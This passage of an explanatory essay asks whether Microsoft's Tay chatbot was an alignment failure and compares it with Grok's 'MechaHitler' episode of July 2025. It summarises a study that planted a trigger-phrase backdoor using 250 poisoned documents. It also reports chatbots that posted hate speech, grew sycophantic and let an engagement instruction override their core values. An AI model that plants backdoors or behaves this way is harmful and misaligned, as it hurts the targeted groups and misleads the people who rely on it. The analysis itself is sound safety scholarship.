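A much larger experiment, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a short trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words). The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish when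 the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise.

A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 did at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

This seems to contradict the earlier toy rule, under which a few hostile messages among many friendly ones have little effect. The difference is probably that the trigger appeared only in the poisoned documents, so no clean text counteracted it, whereas every friendly message counteracts general hostility. Souly and colleagues made their models produce gibberish after a rare phrase, which does not show that 250 tweets could have made Tay racist towards everyone.

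Unlike the Tay case, both experiments had a known quantity of planted data and a clean model for comparison. This made it possible to attribute the change in behaviour to the poison and show how it depended on the amount. Tay's trolls sent an unknown number of messages to a system of unknown design, and people outside Microsoft could observe only the version under attack.

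## Was Tay an alignment failure?

Tay was an alignment failure in the broad sense, because it behaved in ways its makers did not want. There is no evidence that it was one in the narrow sense, which requires a system that competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend. People who disagree about the label often mean different things by it, and they also make different assumptions about where the offensive tweets came from.

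### Two senses of alignment

*The Shadow Self* (2026), a paper on AI agents, gives a common version of the broad definition, in which the alignment problem is to build systems that "reliably do what their designers intend them to do". This definition is simple, but taken literally it makes almost any serious software bug an alignment failure.

In the narrow sense, an alignment failure requires a system that is good at doing something its designers didn't want. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, describes two ways this can happen. In specification gaming, the reward or training data encourages the unwanted behaviour. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns a goal that fits its training data but leads to bad behaviour in new situations. For example, a coding system rewarded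 whenever its code goes live might learn to get code deployed, whether or not the code is good.

Their own definition of misalignment falls between the broad and narrow senses. They distinguish three kinds of harm that could apply to Tay:

- **Misuse:** a user intentionally uses the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the system "knowingly" causes harm against the developer's intent.
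- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing that it will, and the user didn't ask for the harm.

Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" so loosely that the word does not rule Tay out. They count harm as misalignment if it has an "intrinsic reason" that the designers would not endorse, meaning a cause in the system or its training, such as bad training data, that the system could in principle predict. The system doesn't need a long-term plan or even anything most people would call a goal. One of their examples is lending software that rejects too many applicants from minority groups. If a chatbot jokes about death without having been told that the user is at a funeral, the cause is outside the system and the joke counts as a mistake. The two categories can overlap. They are meant to cover harms from AI in general, so they can reasonably be applied to a 2016 chatbot.

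### The case for the label

Several papers call Tay misaligned, usually in passing. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) includes it among the incidents that research on value alignment will need to address. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) lists Tay's tweets among risks that are mostly "AI misaligned values". The same list includes a court case involving ChatGPT, which shows how broadly the phrase can be used. These papers don't argue that Tay was misaligned, but three premises that other people have defended can be combined into an argument that it was.

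One premise, which hardly anyone disputes, is that Tay acted against its makers' values. Microsoft said in its apology, quoted in Inverse's *Did Microsoft's Tay Fail the Turing Test?*, that the tweets did not represent what the company stood for, "nor how we designed Tay". This premise alone is enough to make Tay an alignment failure in the broad sense.

The argument also depends on a flaw in Tay's design. Critics usually complain that imitating people is a poor substitute for good conversation. Miles Brundage, then a doctoral student at Arizona State University, told Inverse that most developers of such bots want a command of language that "responds sensibly to things", and that most humans would not repeat everything someone said to them.

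Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, turned this complaint into a philosophical argument. They called alignment "mimetic" if it makes a system copy what people do or say, and "anchored" if it ties the system's behaviour to basic values such as honesty or fairness. A mimetic machine would be only as honest as the average person, while an anchored one could always be honest, apart from well-known exceptions. Tay was their first example of the mimetic kind. They argued that Tay committed the naturalistic fallacy of inferring what ought to be the case only from what is the case, since it isn't right to tweet racist remarks just because many people do.

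Kim and colleagues argued that it would be self-defeating for Microsoft to add the premise that machines ought to have our values, since people don't want machines to have all the values they observe in other people. They compared Tay with a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep right by watching pedestrians. The wheelchair behaved well because the pedestrians did, but the same method might produce a "demon wheelchair" on a crowded New York street.

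This argument was made on the assumption that Tay's replies changed in response to users' tweets, but the fallacy is the same if Tay copied tweets that Microsoft had collected before launch. The argument applies less well to Tay as a whole, because Microsoft had also added filters and prepared responses, which were crude attempts to impose a standard from outside the data.

The remaining premise is that a system meant for the public should withstand hostile users. Roman Yampolskiy, who headed a cybersecurity laboratory at the University of Louisville and had written about how AI could become dangerous, told TechRepublic that Tay's behaviour "was to be expected". Yampolskiy said that a system that learns from its users will reflect them, so its developers must explicitly teach it what is inappropriate, "like we do with children". Yampolskiy didn't call this an alignment failure in the interview,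 but the remark implies that Microsoft was at fault for not teaching Tay what was inappropriate.

Scherer (2016), in *Tay the Racist Chatbot*, complained that people were blaming the trolls and not the designers who had failed to make Tay "troll-proof". Scherer expected the law to give developers some duty to protect learning systems from corruption. This was partly because a system's bad behaviour might come from thousands of small lessons by different people, and it would be unfair to hold any of them liable.

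Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, combined the last two premises in a section headed "An Example of Real-World Misalignment: Microsoft Tay". They studied systems that learn what to do from several people who want different things. In a simplified version of their model, each of N people demonstrates some level of hostility hᵢ, and the system adopts the average:

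H = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N) / N

Someone who wants the system to end up at a level H* should therefore demonstrate

h = N × H* − (the sum of everyone else's levels)

If nine of ten people are perfectly polite (h = 0) and the tenth wants a slightly rude bot (H = 0.2), the tenth should behave at level 2, ten times ruder than they want the bot to be. If Twitter or their own imagination limits them to level 1, they need extra accounts or extra messages. Fickinger and colleagues identified both tactics in Tay's case, where users sent highly racist inputs in very large numbers. To discourage exaggeration, they suggested learning from actions that, unlike insulting a chatbot, have real consequences for the people who take them.

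The model describes Tay only if Tay learned from its users, which the paper takes for granted. The paper also describes a misalignment between Tay's creators, who mainly wanted it to imitate a normal person, and its users, who wanted entertainment. But Microsoft said it had designed Tay to "engage and entertain people", so that conflict was probably much smaller than the paper suggests. The other conflict it describes, between pranksters and everyone else, is more convincing.

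### The case against

Nobody seems to have published a full case against the label, but people who were making other points have supplied most of its parts.

Tay had no known goal of its own. Louis Rosenberg, founder of Unanimous AI, told TechRepublic that Tay had "no idea what it's saying" and compared it to a parrot that picks up bad words in a seedy bar. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) similarly argues that Tay could associate patterns, but its algorithms could not give it "an epistemology". New America argued that headlines calling Tay a neo-Nazi implied a more coherent ideology than the bot showed.

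This is a good argument against the narrow sense, but it doesn't apply to the broad one. The strongest evidence for the narrow sense would be that Microsoft trained Tay to maximise engagement and that Tay learned to provoke outrage because it increased engagement. That would be specification gaming. XiaoIce's developers did measure success by the length of conversations, but measuring something is different from training a system to maximise it, and no one has shown that Tay optimised for engagement or anything similar.

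People also set out to abuse Tay, which suggests misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that even an aligned system could be catastrophically misused. They were writing about far more powerful AI, but if they are right, a harmful result can't by itself prove misalignment. Misuse doesn't rule out misalignment either, since people can abuse a system that is itself flawed.

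Finally, an echo command that repeats what users dictate is working as built, but that can differ from working as intended. A 2016 press report in the AI Incident Database made a similar point about Tay as a whole, saying that "from a technology standpoint" it had picked up what users were saying and responded accordingly. But whoever wrote the echo rule presumably meant Tay to repeat harmless phrases, and nobody at Microsoft wanted it to produce Nazi slogans under the company's name. Dictated tweets therefore still count as failures in the broad sense, though not very interesting ones, because any machine that copies its input can fail in the same way.

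### Rival descriptions

Most people who wrote about Tay in 2016 didn't discuss alignment. Microsoft described the incident as a security breach. That description fits the coordination on 4chan, but it makes the outcome sound harder to foresee than it was.

Russell Thomas and Davi Ottenheimer saw the echo command as a software defect, which Thomas blamed on poor quality assurance. On this view, Microsoft only needed to notice a feature that should not have been there, not to anticipate trolls. This explanation is much weaker if the command was a deliberate game.

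Caroline Sinders, a researcher who worked on chatbots, wrote in *Microsoft's Tay is an Example of Bad Design* (2016) that if a bot "can be taught to be racist, that's a design flaw". Sinders thought it a gross oversight to assume that users would be polite, especially on Twitter with its history of harassment. Sinders also criticised Microsoft for not preparing responses on subjects such as rape, domestic violence and Gamergate, the online harassment campaign that had targeted Zoë Quinn, though Thomas found that Tay did have a rule for Gamergate. Sinders believed that users had trained Tay, but the criticism holds even if they hadn't, because releasing a bot with an unguarded echo command on Twitter was also bad design.

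The AI researcher Joanna Bryson, in *Bot authoring is not tool building*, focused more on who was responsible. A colleague, Alex Champandard, had argued against blaming people who write bots, since nobody blames Photoshop for what its users make. Bryson replied that Photoshop is a tool for making things, whereas Tay was a finished product that Microsoft had made and invited people to talk to. She argued that bots should never be the responsible party, and praised Microsoft for accepting responsibility. Her view is compatible with every other description here, because Microsoft could be responsible for a breach, a defect or a misaligned system.

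For *Talking to Bots*, Neff and Nagy (2016) collected 1,000 tweets about Tay from different users and found that people mainly saw it either as a victim of human nastiness or as a threat. They argued that Tay's behaviour came from users, designers and software together, since a bot with similar code had behaved well in China. That comparison would be stronger if Microsoft had published either bot's code, or if the two had faced similar users and censorship.

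### How the mechanism changes the verdict

Under the definitions of Shah and colleagues, whether an offensive post by Tay counts as an alignment failure depends on how Tay came to post it. The verdicts below are extrapolations from their definitions, not their own judgments.

| Source of the offensive tweet | Verdict | Rival description that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Echo command | Misuse | Software defect or design failure |
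| Ugly text in the corpus at launch | Misalignment, through bad data | Design failure |
| Memory limited to one user | Misuse, perhaps with misalignment | Design failure |
| Learning shared by all users | Misuse and misalignment together | Security breach |

Memory limited to one user is a borderline case. It resembles sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe, which Shah and colleagues count as misalignment. But someone who spends an hour making a bot agree with Hitler is also misusing it.

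Tay's reply about Ricky Gervais is probably the clearest candidate for misalignment. Nobody was misusing Tay at that moment, and the answer probably came from the original corpus. If so, the reply doesn't support the claim that trolls poisoned Tay.

*The Shadow Self* calls Tay a "classic example" of input-driven misalignment, which is misalignment triggered by malicious inputs. This label rests on an assumption about how Tay failed, because the paper has a separate category for systems whose values change during training or adaptation. If trolls had really poisoned Tay's training data, Tay would belong at least partly in that other category.

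### Grok in July 2025

Grok, the chatbot Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X (formerly Twitter), failed in much the same way nine years after Tay, and xAI explained far more than Microsoft had. On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic replies, in some cases without prompting, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

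xAI said that an update late on 7 July had accidentally brought back old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. Its staff ran experiments to find out which lines had caused the trouble, and blamed three. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. As a result, xAI said, Grok went along with earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused.

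xAI said the update was "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. If a chatbot's reply is written as f(w, x), as earlier, xAI is claiming that x changed and w did not. If that is right, users' posts influenced Grok's replies without any new training, and the incident was not training-data poisoning.

Not everyone accepted this. An expert quoted in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* thought a change in training was a more likely explanation than a system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. The Decoder reported that Musk had recently said he planned to retrain Grok on "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements, but this doesn't show that xAI had done so by July. A person who had worked closely with Grok models told The Information,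 in comments relayed by Futurism, that the underlying model probably had no Nazi tendencies, but that the version on X seemed to lack controls that developers usually add after the first stage of training.

xAI's account also leaves the role of one instruction unclear. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI openly added an instruction not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (Michigan Public, 2025) reports that the company removed an instruction from the system prompt on 8 July. Yet the three lines xAI later blamed do not include the one it had added that weekend.

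Whatever happened that week, earlier training must have played a part. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, pointed out to NPR that developers first train such models on unfiltered text from the internet. An instruction to match the tone of extremist posts can only produce fluent antisemitism if the model has already learned how antisemites write. Training therefore probably supplied the ability. The published evidence points more to the instructions as the trigger, though most of that evidence comes from xAI.

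Another Grok fault that month shows that public posts can change a chatbot's answers to uninvolved users without any retraining. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme from the earlier incident and repeated it, according to an xAI statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025).

The July posts were an alignment failure in the broad sense, since xAI said that Grok had deviated from its intended behaviour. Musk described the problem as misuse. He said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and PC Gamer reported that he also blamed a fault in the system prompt that let people manipulate it. But misuse can't explain the unprompted replies. Whether those replies were misalignment under Shah and colleagues' definition depends on whether a developer's standing instructions count as part of the system.

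Grok also came closer than Tay to an alignment failure in the narrow sense. According to xAI, the instructions led it to ignore its "core values" in some cases to make its replies engaging, which sounds like competent pursuit of the wrong goal. But on xAI's account, Grok got that goal from an instruction someone at the company had written, not from training.
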